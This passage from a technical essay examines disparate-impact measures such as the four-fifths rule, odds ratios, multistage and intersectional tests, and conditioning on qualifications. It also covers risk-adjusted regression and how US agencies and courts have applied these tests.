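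The order of subtraction also matters. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) puts the disadvantaged group first, which reverses the sign of the explained part. Subtracting that version from a gap of 10.6 points gives an unexplained gap of 18.2 points instead of 3.0. Žliobaitė and colleagues call the unexplained part "bad" discrimination, and the 2013 title uses the word "illegal". Both labels are too strong, because some of the unexplained part may come from a legitimate factor that the analyst left out.

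### Common and rare selections

A ratio test allows a gap of up to ε times the higher rate. With a tolerance of ε = 0.2, the gap can be ten percentage points when the higher rate is 50 percent, but only one point when it is 5 percent. Among 1,000 members of the group with the lower rate, the shortfall could be up to 100 people in the first case and ten in the second.

The obvious remedy is to report both the ratio and the difference, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does. But the two can disagree, so someone has to decide which one counts. An auditor could require a tool to pass both, for example with a ratio of at least 0.8 and a difference of at most five percentage points. The ratio would be the stricter requirement when the higher rate is below 25 percent, and the difference would be stricter above that. This seems sensible, but the auditor would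 have to justify two thresholds instead of one.

### Selections and rejections

Suppose a benefits office approves 98 percent of group A's claims and 94 percent of group B's. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.96, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But the office rejects 2 percent of group A's claims and 6 percent of group B's, so a claim from group B is three times as likely to be rejected.

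Passing the ratio test on selection rates guarantees passing it on rejection rates only when the higher selection rate is at most 1/(1 + τ). The worst pair of selection rates that still passes is p and τp. The corresponding rejection rates are 1 − p and 1 − τp, and their ratio is at least τ only if p is at most 1/(1 + τ). For τ = 0.8, that is about 56 percent. Above this point the two tests can disagree, and as p approaches 100 percent, the ratio of the higher rejection rate to the lower can grow without limit.

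Foulds and colleagues apply the limit to every outcome, so their measure covers rejections too. In one of their examples, two groups average 10 and 12 points on a hiring test, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a pass mark of 10.5, 31 percent of the lower-scoring group and 93 percent of the other pass, a selection ratio of 0.33. The lower-scoring group is about ten times as likely to be rejected. If the employer cut the pass mark to 9, the pass rates would be 84 and 99.9 percent. The selection ratio would rise to 0.84, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the lower-scoring group would be nearly 120 times as likely to be rejected.

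The lower pass mark cuts the share of the lower-scoring group that the employer rejects from 69 to 16 percent, so it would be odd to say that it made things much worse. Testing rejections as well has this drawback because a few rejections can produce a very large ratio when almost everyone succeeds. With approval rates of 99.9 and 99.5 percent, one group is five times as likely to be rejected, but the difference is four people in a thousand.

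Another remedy is the odds ratio, one of the measures that *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) reviews. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so the benefits office gives group A odds of 49 to 1 and group B odds of 15.7 to 1, for an odds ratio of 0.32. Counting rejections instead inverts the ratio to 1/0.32, or 3.1, so the odds ratio describes the same disparity whichever outcome the tester counts.

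People can easily misread an odds ratio of 0.32 as meaning that group B has about a third of group A's chance of approval, when it actually has 96 percent of that chance. The four-fifths threshold is also much stricter for odds ratios. Selection rates of 50 and 44 percent have an impact ratio of 0.88 but an odds ratio of 0.79.

The overall odds ratio can also fall outside the range of the stratum odds ratios, even when both groups have the same mix of strata. Suppose half of each group holds a certificate. An employer picks 90 percent of group A's certificate holders and 80 percent of group B's, and 20 percent of group A's other applicants and 10 percent of group B's. The odds ratio is 0.44 in both strata, but the overall selection rates are 55 and 45 percent, which give an odds ratio of 0.67. When groups have the same mix of strata, the overall impact ratio always lies between the stratum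 impact ratios. In this example, it is 0.82, and the stratum ratios are 0.89 and 0.50.

### Several stages

Many selection procedures have several stages, such as a CV screen, a test and an interview. A group's overall pass rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, counting only the people who reached that stage. The ratios between groups therefore multiply too. Three stages with ratios of 0.9 give an overall ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so an employer can meet the four-fifths rule at every stage and fail it overall. If each ratio is exactly 0.8, the overall ratio is about 0.51. To guarantee 0.8 over three stages, each stage would need a ratio of at least 0.93.

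Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove a similar result for equal opportunity, which requires equal success rates among qualified people only. Their proof assumes that "qualified" means the same thing at both stages, which they admit is often unrealistic. A good candidate who never got advice on writing a CV may be qualified for the job but fall short of the screener's standard for an interview. A company could then treat everyone with a good CV equally, and all suitable interviewees equally, and still be unfair overall. Conditional statistical parity has the same limitation, because the ratios multiply within a stratum only if every stage uses the same strata.

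A later stage can also make up for an earlier one. A ratio of 0.8 at the first stage and 1.25 at the second gives an overall ratio of 1. In Bower and colleagues' example, ten of 100 applicants belong to a minority, and the company interviews 20 people and hires two. If the company triples the minority's relative chance at either stage, the expected number of minority hires is 0.5. It interviews five minority applicants if it does this at the interview stage and two if it waits until the hiring stage. But if the first stage lets through only one or two people from a group, even hiring all of them may not correct the imbalance.

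The remedy is to calculate the ratio from application to final offer as well as at each stage. This requires someone to follow applicants through the whole process, which may be hard if different companies run the stages. The stage ratios are still needed because a later stage can offset a low ratio at an earlier one, so that the final ratio looks acceptable.

### Zero rates

If one group's true selection rate is zero and the other's is positive, the ratio is zero and the tool fails at any tolerance below 1, whether the other group's rate is 90 percent or 0.1 percent. If the tester always puts the same group in the denominator and that group has the zero rate, the ratio is undefined.

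With real data, a common fix is smoothing, adding the same small number to the count of each outcome before calculating the rates. Suppose an employer picks three of ten applicants from one group and none of four from another. Adding 1 to each count of selections and rejections changes the rates to 4/12 and 1/6, for a ratio of 0.5. Adding 0.1 instead gives a ratio of 0.08. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, warn that in small samples the added number almost entirely determines the result. Smoothing also assigns a 50 percent selection rate to a group with no applicants, even though there is no data on how the tool would treat its members.

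### More than two groups

With several groups, the test compares the lowest rate with the highest, so each group's result depends on the other groups' rates. Suppose the rates are 50, 42 and 41 percent, so that every group passes. If the employer raises the second group's rate to 52 percent, that group becomes the reference and the third group's ratio drops from 0.82 to 0.79. The third group now fails, although its own rate has not changed. The reference group may also differ between strata. The result for W still holds, because if the lowest and highest rates in a stratum pass, so does every other pair in that stratum.

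Žliobaitė lists three ways to handle many groups: compare every pair, compare each group with everyone else, or compare each with one regular group. After talking to legal experts, she recommends reporting the worst result. She also mentions adding up the results weighted by group size, but then a severe disparity hardly counts if the group is small. Foulds and colleagues give an example in which 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority get the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is 0.125 whatever the groups' sizes, but a measure that weights by size is 0.175 if the minority is half the population and only 0.007 if it is 1 percent.

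### Intersections of groups

A tool can select men and women at equal rates, and Black and White applicants at equal rates, while selecting Black women at a lower rate than other subgroups. Suppose four subgroups are the same size, and a tool selects 60 percent of White women and Black men but 40 percent of White men and Black women. The rate for each sex and each race is 50 percent, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1, but the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest is 0.67.

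Foulds and colleagues prove that a tool that passes for every combination of sex and race also passes for sex and race separately. Women's overall rate is an average of the rates for White women, Black women and so on, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates.

Both subgroups and strata involve averaging, but the guarantee holds only for subgroups, because an intersectional test compares every subgroup with every other, including Black women with White men. Conditional statistical parity compares certificate holders only with other certificate holders. A tester could get the same guarantee for strata by also comparing group B's uncertified applicants with group A's certificate holders, but then the certificate would no longer count as a reason for different treatment.

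A decision process can pass the four-fifths rule for sex and for race separately but fail it for the two combined. Molina and Loiseau show that the ratios multiply if the attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and among people who got the same decision, though they say this is almost never true in practice. Under those conditions, a ratio of 0.85 for sex and another of 0.85 for race give 0.72 between the worst-off and best-off subgroups.

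Foulds and colleagues' figures suggest that multiplying the ratios for race and sex gives only a rough estimate of the ratio for the two combined. On the COMPAS data, the worst ratio for any outcome was 0.90 by race and 0.40 by sex. Their product is 0.36, but the worst ratio for the combination was 0.27. On a set of US census data, the ratios were 0.40 by race and 0.36 by sex, and the combination was 0.17, slightly better than the product of 0.14.

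Testing every combination of attributes directly soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 subgroups and many will have few or no members. Molina and Loiseau therefore propose a weaker standard that allows disparities larger than ε if they are rare enough in the population. This makes the problem more manageable, but a tool could meet the standard however badly it treated a very small subgroup.

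## Arguments over which factors may be conditioned on

### Department choice at Berkeley

The standard example of a factor that changes the result is department in the 1973 Berkeley admissions data. Women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall, but at a slightly higher rate after conditioning on department. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole.

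The contrast is sharper in the six largest departments. Together they admitted 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a ratio of 0.68, which would fail a four-fifths test. Taken separately, five of the six would pass, and the other would fail because it admitted 62 percent of men and 82 percent of women. After conditioning on department, the only failure therefore disadvantages men rather than women.

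Whether this clears the university depends partly on why women applied where they did. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, call department choice a "fair variable", meaning a choice applicants make before the decision, whose effects don't count as unfairness. Bickel and his co-authors, however, thought that schooling and socialization had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If so, discrimination partly shaped where women applied, even if the committees treated all applicants to each department equally.

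Applicants also don't control how many places each department has. Suppose a university moves places from a department that mostly women apply to into one that mostly men apply to. If each committee still admits men and women at equal rates, conditional statistical parity holds, but fewer women get in. Conditioning on department is therefore reasonable when judging the committees, but a poor way to judge how the university allocates its places.

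### Qualifications and where they come from

The main argument for conditioning is that groups can differ in relevant qualifications. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a company that requires its software engineers to have a computer science degree. The requirement excludes a larger share of Black than of white potential applicants, but the degree teaches skills the job uses. To equalize selection rates without conditioning on the degree, the company might have to turn away people who can do the job or hire people who can't.

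The argument is even stronger when a decision that looks favourable is bad for some of the people who receive it. In an updated version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give the example of diabetes screening. A blood test has small drawbacks, such as time off work, so a person who certainly doesn't have diabetes is better off without one. If one group has a higher risk, screening both groups at the same rate means that either some members of the higher-risk group miss a useful test or some low-risk members of the other group take a pointless one.

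The argument against conditioning is that L may measure what matters poorly, or may accurately record the effects of an injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate these problems with a credit example from Reuben Binns. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, so the records understate how reliable women are, which is measurement bias. Or the records may be accurate, and women may find it harder to repay because more of them are single parents. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life's bias", meaning anything that leads people with the same potential at birth to end up with different abilities. In both cases, a tester who conditions on repayment history excuses the resulting gap in loans.

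Life's bias may sometimes be acceptable. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust if people aren't responsible for them. John Rawls allowed inequalities that come from natural talent, provided that social class doesn't influence them and that the institutions behind them do as much as possible for the worst off. Others think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and raises those children's test scores. People can therefore agree about how a qualification arose but disagree about whether to condition on it.

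Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the natural rule that statistical parity should be required if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and the differences between them come from measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

In one example, discrimination has led members of one group to live near polluting factories, and a severe congenital disorder is more common among them. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines. If a perfectly accurate test decides who gets the treatment, this group gets it more often, which violates statistical parity. But everyone who needs the treatment gets it and nobody else suffers the migraines, so no individual has a reason to want a different decision.

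In the other example, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mainly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, purely because people mildly prefer to live near members of their own group. Sending the drones where they save the most lives gives city dwellers perhaps ten times the suburban residents' chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness requires a more equal chance here, even though no injustice produced the difference. They accept that the rescuers should balance this against the number of lives saved, and that the example is less robust than the medical one.

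The history of a factor doesn't settle whether conditional statistical parity should accept it as L. The disorder is acceptable despite its unjust distribution, and population density is doubtful even though no injustice produced its distribution. The medical example doesn't transfer easily to hiring, because people without the disorder are glad not to get the treatment, while most people without a certificate still want the job. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place at an overly demanding university can also harm the student. That is true, but it applies to only some of the applicants a university rejects.

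### Fair and unfair paths

Causal models let people argue about how a factor produces a disparity instead of accepting or rejecting the factor as a whole. If group membership affects who can get a certificate, and the certificate affects the decision, the certificate is a mediator. Group membership may also affect the decision through other paths, including a direct one in which the tool uses group membership itself. Someone who thinks the path through the certificate is fair will object only to the differences produced by the other paths.

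*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides the gap between two groups' predictions into three parts. The direct effect doesn't pass through any other measured variable, and the indirect effect passes through mediators. The "spurious" effect comes from variables such as age, which may be correlated with race although race doesn't cause them. Someone then has to decide which of these effects count as a business necessity in the legal sense.

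An effect that is a business necessity must contribute exactly as much to the gap in predictions as it does to the gap in real outcomes, and any other effect must contribute nothing. This limit on permitted effects is a useful addition, because conditional statistical parity lets a tool's designer reward a certificate as heavily as they like. Suppose differences in certificates produce a four-point gap between groups in the share of people who would do a job well. A tool that predicts job performance could then have a four-point gap from certificates, but an eight-point gap would fail.

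Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistical parity corresponds to permitting none of the paths. Permitting all of them leads to predictive parity, which means that people with the same prediction have the same real outcomes on average, whatever their group. Choosing between these criteria therefore partly means deciding which paths are fair, and there are many intermediate options that permit only some of them.

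One test of the method used COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The test assumed a court that permits differences due to age and sex but not differences due to race itself or to criminal history and the current charge. Race had a direct effect of about six percentage points on the predictions but almost none on actual reoffending. The effect through criminal history and the charge was 7.7 points for the predictions and 5.1 for actual reoffending. COMPAS therefore showed both kinds of forbidden difference. It might well have failed even if the court had permitted differences due to criminal history, because its predictions would then have had to match the 5.1-point effect on actual reoffending, and the margins of error around the two figures barely overlap.

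The method assumes that no unmeasured variable influences both the mediators and the outcome, which is a strong assumption in policing. It also treats race as a cause, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, doubt that anyone can rigorously define the effect of such a fixed trait. Finally, Plečko and Bareinboim expect law and social consensus to determine which paths are business necessities, but there is no consensus on that question, which is the subject of the Berkeley dispute.

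### When the factor has a hidden second cause

Xu and colleagues prefer plain conditioning because causal methods need strong assumptions. But a tester who compares people with the same L is also making a causal assumption, and the comparison can be badly misleading if L depends on both group membership and something the tester can't see.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and half of each group is skilled. A tool gives everyone a work sample and picks 60 percent of the skilled applicants and 20 percent of the others, whatever their group. It ignores certificates. The tester can see who has a certificate but not who is skilled.

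In group A, certificates are cheap, and 450 skilled and 350 unskilled people have one. In group B they are expensive, and only 200 people, all skilled, have one. The last column of the table is for a biased tool that cuts both of group B's selection rates by a quarter, to 45 and 15 percent.

| | Group A, either tool | Group B, fair tool | Group B, biased tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
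| Without certificate | 60 of 200 (30%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 210 of 800 (26.25%) |
| All applicants | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The fair tool has an overall ratio of 1, but its ratio among certificate holders is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule and makes the tool appear biased against group A. The biased tool passes in both strata, with ratios of 0.94 and 0.88, although it picks members of group B only three-quarters as often as equally skilled members of group A.

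This happens because the certificate is stronger evidence of skill in group B. All of group B's holders are skilled, compared with 56 percent of group A's, so a fair tool should pick a larger share of them. The certificate has two separate causes, group membership and skill, and statisticians call such a variable a collider. Conditioning on it makes the two causes look related even though they are independent among all applicants.

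Berkeley may have had the same problem. If discouragement kept all but the strongest women from applying to some departments, the women who applied there would have been better qualified on average than the men, and equal admission rates would have meant a higher standard for women. Even the department that admitted 82 percent of its female applicants could have been biased against them. The admission rates alone can't show whether this happened.

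### Too few controls and too many

Most statistical studies of discrimination use regression to estimate how much group membership matters after controlling for other variables. Choosing those variables raises the same problem as choosing L.

Leaving out a relevant control causes omitted-variable bias. Jung and colleagues give the example of lending officers who consider applicants' payment history. If payment history is correlated with race but is missing from the data, the regression can indicate discrimination where there is none. Including an irrelevant control causes included-variable bias, a term coined by the legal scholar Ian Ayres. An analyst who controlled for vocal register when testing for sex discrimination would probably underestimate the discrimination, because vocal register is so closely tied to sex.

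Vocal register is an obvious proxy, but many variables are harder to classify. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race and also contain legitimate information about the value of a house. An analyst risks omitted-variable bias by leaving it out and included-variable bias by putting it in. As a compromise, Ayres proposes including such variables but capping their influence at a level the analyst can justify, although Jung and colleagues point out that the cap is hard to determine in practice.

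Ayres's main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a company could not require a high school diploma for promotion when the diploma had little to do with performance and excluded many more Black workers. Controlling for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap in promotions, for the same reason that conditioning on height hides the disparity in the stockroom example.

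Jung and colleagues give a simple example in the supplement to *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half the workers are Black and half are white, and half of all workers have diplomas. Nobody without a diploma gets a promotion. For those with one, the probability of promotion equals the share of workers with less experience. Let ρ be the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. The racial gap in promotion is zero among workers with the same experience and diploma status, but it averages ρ/2 among workers with the same experience only.

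If ρ is −0.4, then 30 percent of Black workers and 70 percent of white workers have diplomas. Their average promotion rates are 15 and 35 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.43 at every level of experience. If the diploma is added to L, the ratio among diploma holders is 1. The 0.43 ratio is the relevant one only because the diploma had little to do with doing the job.

Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to avoid sorting variables into good and bad. The analyst first estimates the probability of the outcome that the decision maker cares about, using all available information, including race, and then compares decisions for people with the same estimate. In effect, L becomes the estimated risk, and other variables count only as far as they predict it.

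Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people without any controls, but only 1.2 times as high with every available control. Officers frisk people to find weapons, yet an estimated 2.7 percent of the stopped white people were carrying one, compared with 1.5 percent of the stopped Black people. Differences in risk therefore can't explain why officers frisked Black people more. After adjusting for risk, Jung and colleagues found substantially larger disparities than the regression with every control showed.

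They also tested the method on simulated stops in which officers did not consider race. The officers still responded to factors that were correlated with race but did not justify a frisk, so the true risk-adjusted odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures almost exactly. The regression with every control found almost no disparity, which correctly indicated that officers did not use race directly but missed the policy's disparate effect.

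Grossman and colleagues applied a similar method to about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a comparable risk of carrying contraband. They could have found more contraband, with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities, by searching everyone above a fixed level of estimated risk. This is stronger evidence than the adjusted gap alone because it shows that the disparity was not necessary for finding contraband.

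Risk adjustment works best when there is one clear goal and a good record of whether the decision achieved it. A frisk either finds a weapon or doesn't, but employers may want several things from a worker and see the results only for the people they hire. Even in the police data, officers may have noticed behaviour they didn't record. Jung and colleagues therefore calculate how an unrecorded factor of a given strength would change the disparity. The value of the outcome may also vary. If finding a weapon matters more near a school, the analyst may want to control for location, which can bring included-variable bias back.

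### One threshold and different risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. If the distribution of risk differs between groups, this policy will give them different selection rates. Statistics such as selection rates and error rates therefore partly reflect the groups' risks, not only how the decision maker treats them. This problem is called infra-marginality, because the statistics average over everyone in a group, including people far from the margin. The margin is the threshold, where a small change in risk changes the decision.

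Jung and colleagues give an example in which a bank lends to anyone who is at least 90 percent likely to repay. White applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. Suppose that 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants have the higher chance of repaying. These are then the approval rates, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.67.

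To raise the ratio to 0.8, the bank could approve eight more of every 100 Black applicants, choosing from those with a 50 percent chance of repaying. Or it could refuse ten of the 60 safe white applicants, who are almost certain to repay. Either way, it would treat applicants with the same chance of repaying differently according to race. A tolerance reduces this problem but does not remove it, since exact parity would require 20 extra approvals instead of eight. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues likewise think their criticism still applies in spirit when a fairness rule is only approximate.

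Comparing how often each group repays is also misleading here. The bank uses the same threshold for everyone, but white borrowers repay 95 percent of the time and Black borrowers 99 percent, which makes it look as if the bank demands more of Black applicants.

Conditional statistical parity avoids the objection if L is the risk estimate itself, because everyone with the same estimate gets the same decision. With a coarser L, the problem recurs within each stratum. Two groups with "good" credit histories may have different mixes of excellent and barely acceptable borrowers, and a lender that applies a single threshold will then approve them at different rates.

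But a single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers and so scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be right on average for every group in each neighbourhood, and its threshold is the same for everyone, yet it refuses creditworthy people who live in risky areas. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the same point. It measures how far decisions depart from a single threshold on true risk, and proves that, for well-behaved data and within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less. Inaccurate classifiers must depart to some degree. A lender that defends a low impact ratio by citing its single threshold should therefore have to show that its scores are accurate.

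The outcome that the scores predict may be biased too. Police arrest Black and white people who commit the same offence at different rates, particularly for minor drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can exaggerate how often Black defendants will reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead. Researchers believe these arrests are less prone to this error, but using them changes what the tool predicts.

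Even perfect estimates reflect existing differences in risk, including any that come from unjust life's bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a lender may sometimes use different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. The updated version of their paper argues for judging policies by their consequences. In its example of college admissions, several popular fairness criteria lead to a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have chosen by pursuing those goals directly. This is a good reason not to design an admissions policy around a parity criterion, but a weaker objection to calculating a ratio afterward to flag the policy for review.

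### Testing a proposed factor

The simplest test is whether L predicts the outcome at all. Grossman and colleagues use it to distinguish the computer science degree from the diploma in *Griggs*. The test screens out arbitrary requirements, but almost any qualification predicts performance slightly. Jung and colleagues concede that even the diploma probably did. A factor can therefore pass and still influence decisions far more than its predictive power justifies. Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement that a permitted effect on decisions match the corresponding effect on real outcomes would catch this, if their causal model is right.

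A more demanding test is whether L predicts the outcome equally well in each group, which Ayres calls subgroup validity. For example, women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women. The test would also expose the collider in the example with the work samples. In group A, 56 percent of certificate holders and 25 percent of the others are skilled. In group B, the figures are 100 and 37.5 percent. An employer could find this difference by later measuring the skill of a random sample from each group.

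Employers usually see the performance only of people they hired, who are not a random sample. Subgroup validity also depends on an unbiased measure of the outcome. If supervisors rate certificate holders higher because certificates impress them, the certificate will predict ratings equally well in every group, even if it has little to do with the work. And a certificate can predict real performance equally well in both groups even if one group had much less chance to take the course.

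A tester can also check who controls the factor. Duke Power chose to require a diploma, and a university decides how many places each department has, so conditioning on diplomas or departments shields the institution's own choice from scrutiny. This check needs no outcome data, which makes it useful when performance is hard to measure. But it misses unfair factors that other institutions created, such as a criminal record that reflects biased policing, and it would wrongly count against an employer who set a job requirement for good reasons.

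## The four-fifths rule in regulations and court decisions

In US employment law, an agency or court first compares selection rates across all applicants. If one group's rate is much lower, the employer then has to defend whatever requirement caused the gap as legitimate. The four-fifths rule covers only the comparison, so it is a version of statistical parity with a tolerance, although testers now also use the four-fifths threshold for conditional statistical parity.

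### From California to the Uniform Guidelines

The figure of 80 percent comes from California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission set up a committee of 32 testing professionals, and in October 1972 it published guidelines on employee selection that contained the rule. Dan Biddle, a testing consultant, traces the figure to two compromises in his handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005). Members of the committee wanted a statistical test, but the commission's staff could not realistically have carried it out. Some members favoured a ratio of 70 percent and others 90, and they settled on 80.

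The EEOC's 1970 guidelines had no numerical threshold. In 1976 the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission issued rival guidelines that included the four-fifths rule, while the EEOC kept its own. In 1978 all four agencies agreed on the Uniform Guidelines, which also included the rule.

The agencies explained their choice in a set of official questions and answers in 1979. They described the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on "serious discrepancies" and said it was not a legal definition. They also said the rule did not mean that they would tolerate up to 20 percent discrimination, because the ratio supports only an initial inference and an employer above the threshold may still be breaking the law. These are good reasons for an agency with limited staff to have some threshold, but they don't explain why it should be 80 percent instead of 75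 or 85.

### The wording of the rule

The rule, in section 1607.4(D) of the Guidelines, compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of "the group with the highest rate". If women have the highest rate, men have the potential claim. In their 1979 answers, the agencies told employers to compare the sexes with each other and the racial and ethnic groups with each other, but not subgroups such as Black women. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to adversely affect a subgroup, though the arithmetic of intersections shows that it can.

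A ratio below four-fifths "will generally be regarded" by the federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one generally will not. The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. The rule describes only how the agencies will treat a ratio, and it does not bind courts.

A smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The agencies gave the example of an employer that rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of others. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, for a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. With nationwide data supporting these figures, the agencies would treat this as adverse impact.

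A smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. If a firm is known for hostility to women, perhaps only the most determined and best qualified women will apply, and their selection rate may match the men's.

A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An employer that hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The same applies if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual. Suppose the employer in the certificate example runs an outreach programme that brings in 200 more applicants from group B, none of whom has a certificate. At the tool's present rate for applicants without one, 18 of them get interviews. Group B's interviews rise from 117 to 135, but its selection rate falls to 19.3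 percent and the impact ratio drops from 0.69 to 0.57. Without this exception, the rule would penalise employers for such outreach.

The rest of the section allows the agencies to look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure in use elsewhere, if the numbers are too small. They may also infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required records if the employer has unusually few employees from a group.

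### How courts have used the ratio

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 48 Black and 259 white state employees took a written test for promotion to supervisor. The pass rate was 54 percent for Black candidates and 80 percent for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates, or 23 and 14 percent of those who took the test. Over the whole process, the ratio was 1.70 in favour of the Black candidates. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

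The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, protects each person's opportunity to compete. The Black employees who failed the test gained nothing when the state promoted other Black employees. The dissenters thought a claim based on a disparity between groups should fail if the group as a whole did well. The Guidelines are closer to the dissent, because the agencies usually take no action against an employer whose overall process passes. After *Teal*, an employer can satisfy the agencies and still lose to a private plaintiff over one stage of the process.

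*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended disparate impact to subjective decisions, such as a supervisor's choice of whom to promote. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, wrote that the Court had never adopted a "rigid mathematical formula" for the size of the disparity, but had required it to be large enough to suggest that the practice caused it. She noted that the 80 percent figure had drawn technical criticism and had served the courts only as a rule of thumb.

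Courts often ask how many standard deviations separate the actual result from the one expected by chance, instead of applying the four-fifths rule. This test comes from *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination in which the Supreme Court said that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would be suspect. A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15, or 3.7 percent, were Black. Among qualified teachers in the area, 15.4 percent were Black if the city was included, which made the shortfall more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 percent and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

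If everyone in these pools had applied, the impact ratios would have been 0.21 and 0.64. Both fail the four-fifths rule, but only the larger gap, with the ratio of 0.21, meets the *Hazelwood* standard. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which area was the right one.

Appeals courts disagree about gaps that are statistically significant but too small to violate the four-fifths rule. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 455 of 508 white police officers and 50 of 64 Black officers passed a written exam for promotion to sergeant, so the Black officers' pass rate was 0.87 times the white officers' rate. The gap was statistically significant, but the Second Circuit considered it too small to matter, partly because it would not have been statistically significant if two more Black officers had passed.

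In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), a consultant had lowered the pass mark on a police promotion test from 70 to 66 so that the results would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The Sixth Circuit still upheld a finding of adverse impact, based on other statistics.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit found disparate impact even though the impact ratio was well above four-fifths. Boston tested its police officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3 percent of Black officers and 0.3 percent of white officers tested positive. If a negative test is the favourable decision, the impact ratio is 0.99. The court held that the gap was enough because it was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to produce one so large. It refused to require practical significance as well, because the term has no precise definition and because employers with a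 trivial disparity have other protections, including the chance to justify the practice. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider that justification.

A ratio below four-fifths does not settle a case either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), minority firefighters in New Haven had passed promotion exams at roughly half the rate of white candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The exams were job-related, and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

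### Applicants, qualified applicants and business necessity

The Guidelines define the selection rate as the proportion of "applicants or candidates" whom the employer selects. The denominator includes people who lack a qualification the employer wants. In the certificate example, the four-fifths rule therefore applies to the ratio for all applicants, 0.69, and not to the two ratios of 0.90.

Courts sometimes restrict the comparison to qualified people, as in *Hazelwood* and *Wards Cove*. This restriction is one of the two closest legal counterparts of a legitimate factor. Similarly, a 2005 Labor Department rule for federal contractors counted people who applied online as applicants only if they had the job's basic qualifications. If the certificate were such a qualification, a contractor would compare only certificate holders and report a ratio of 0.90.

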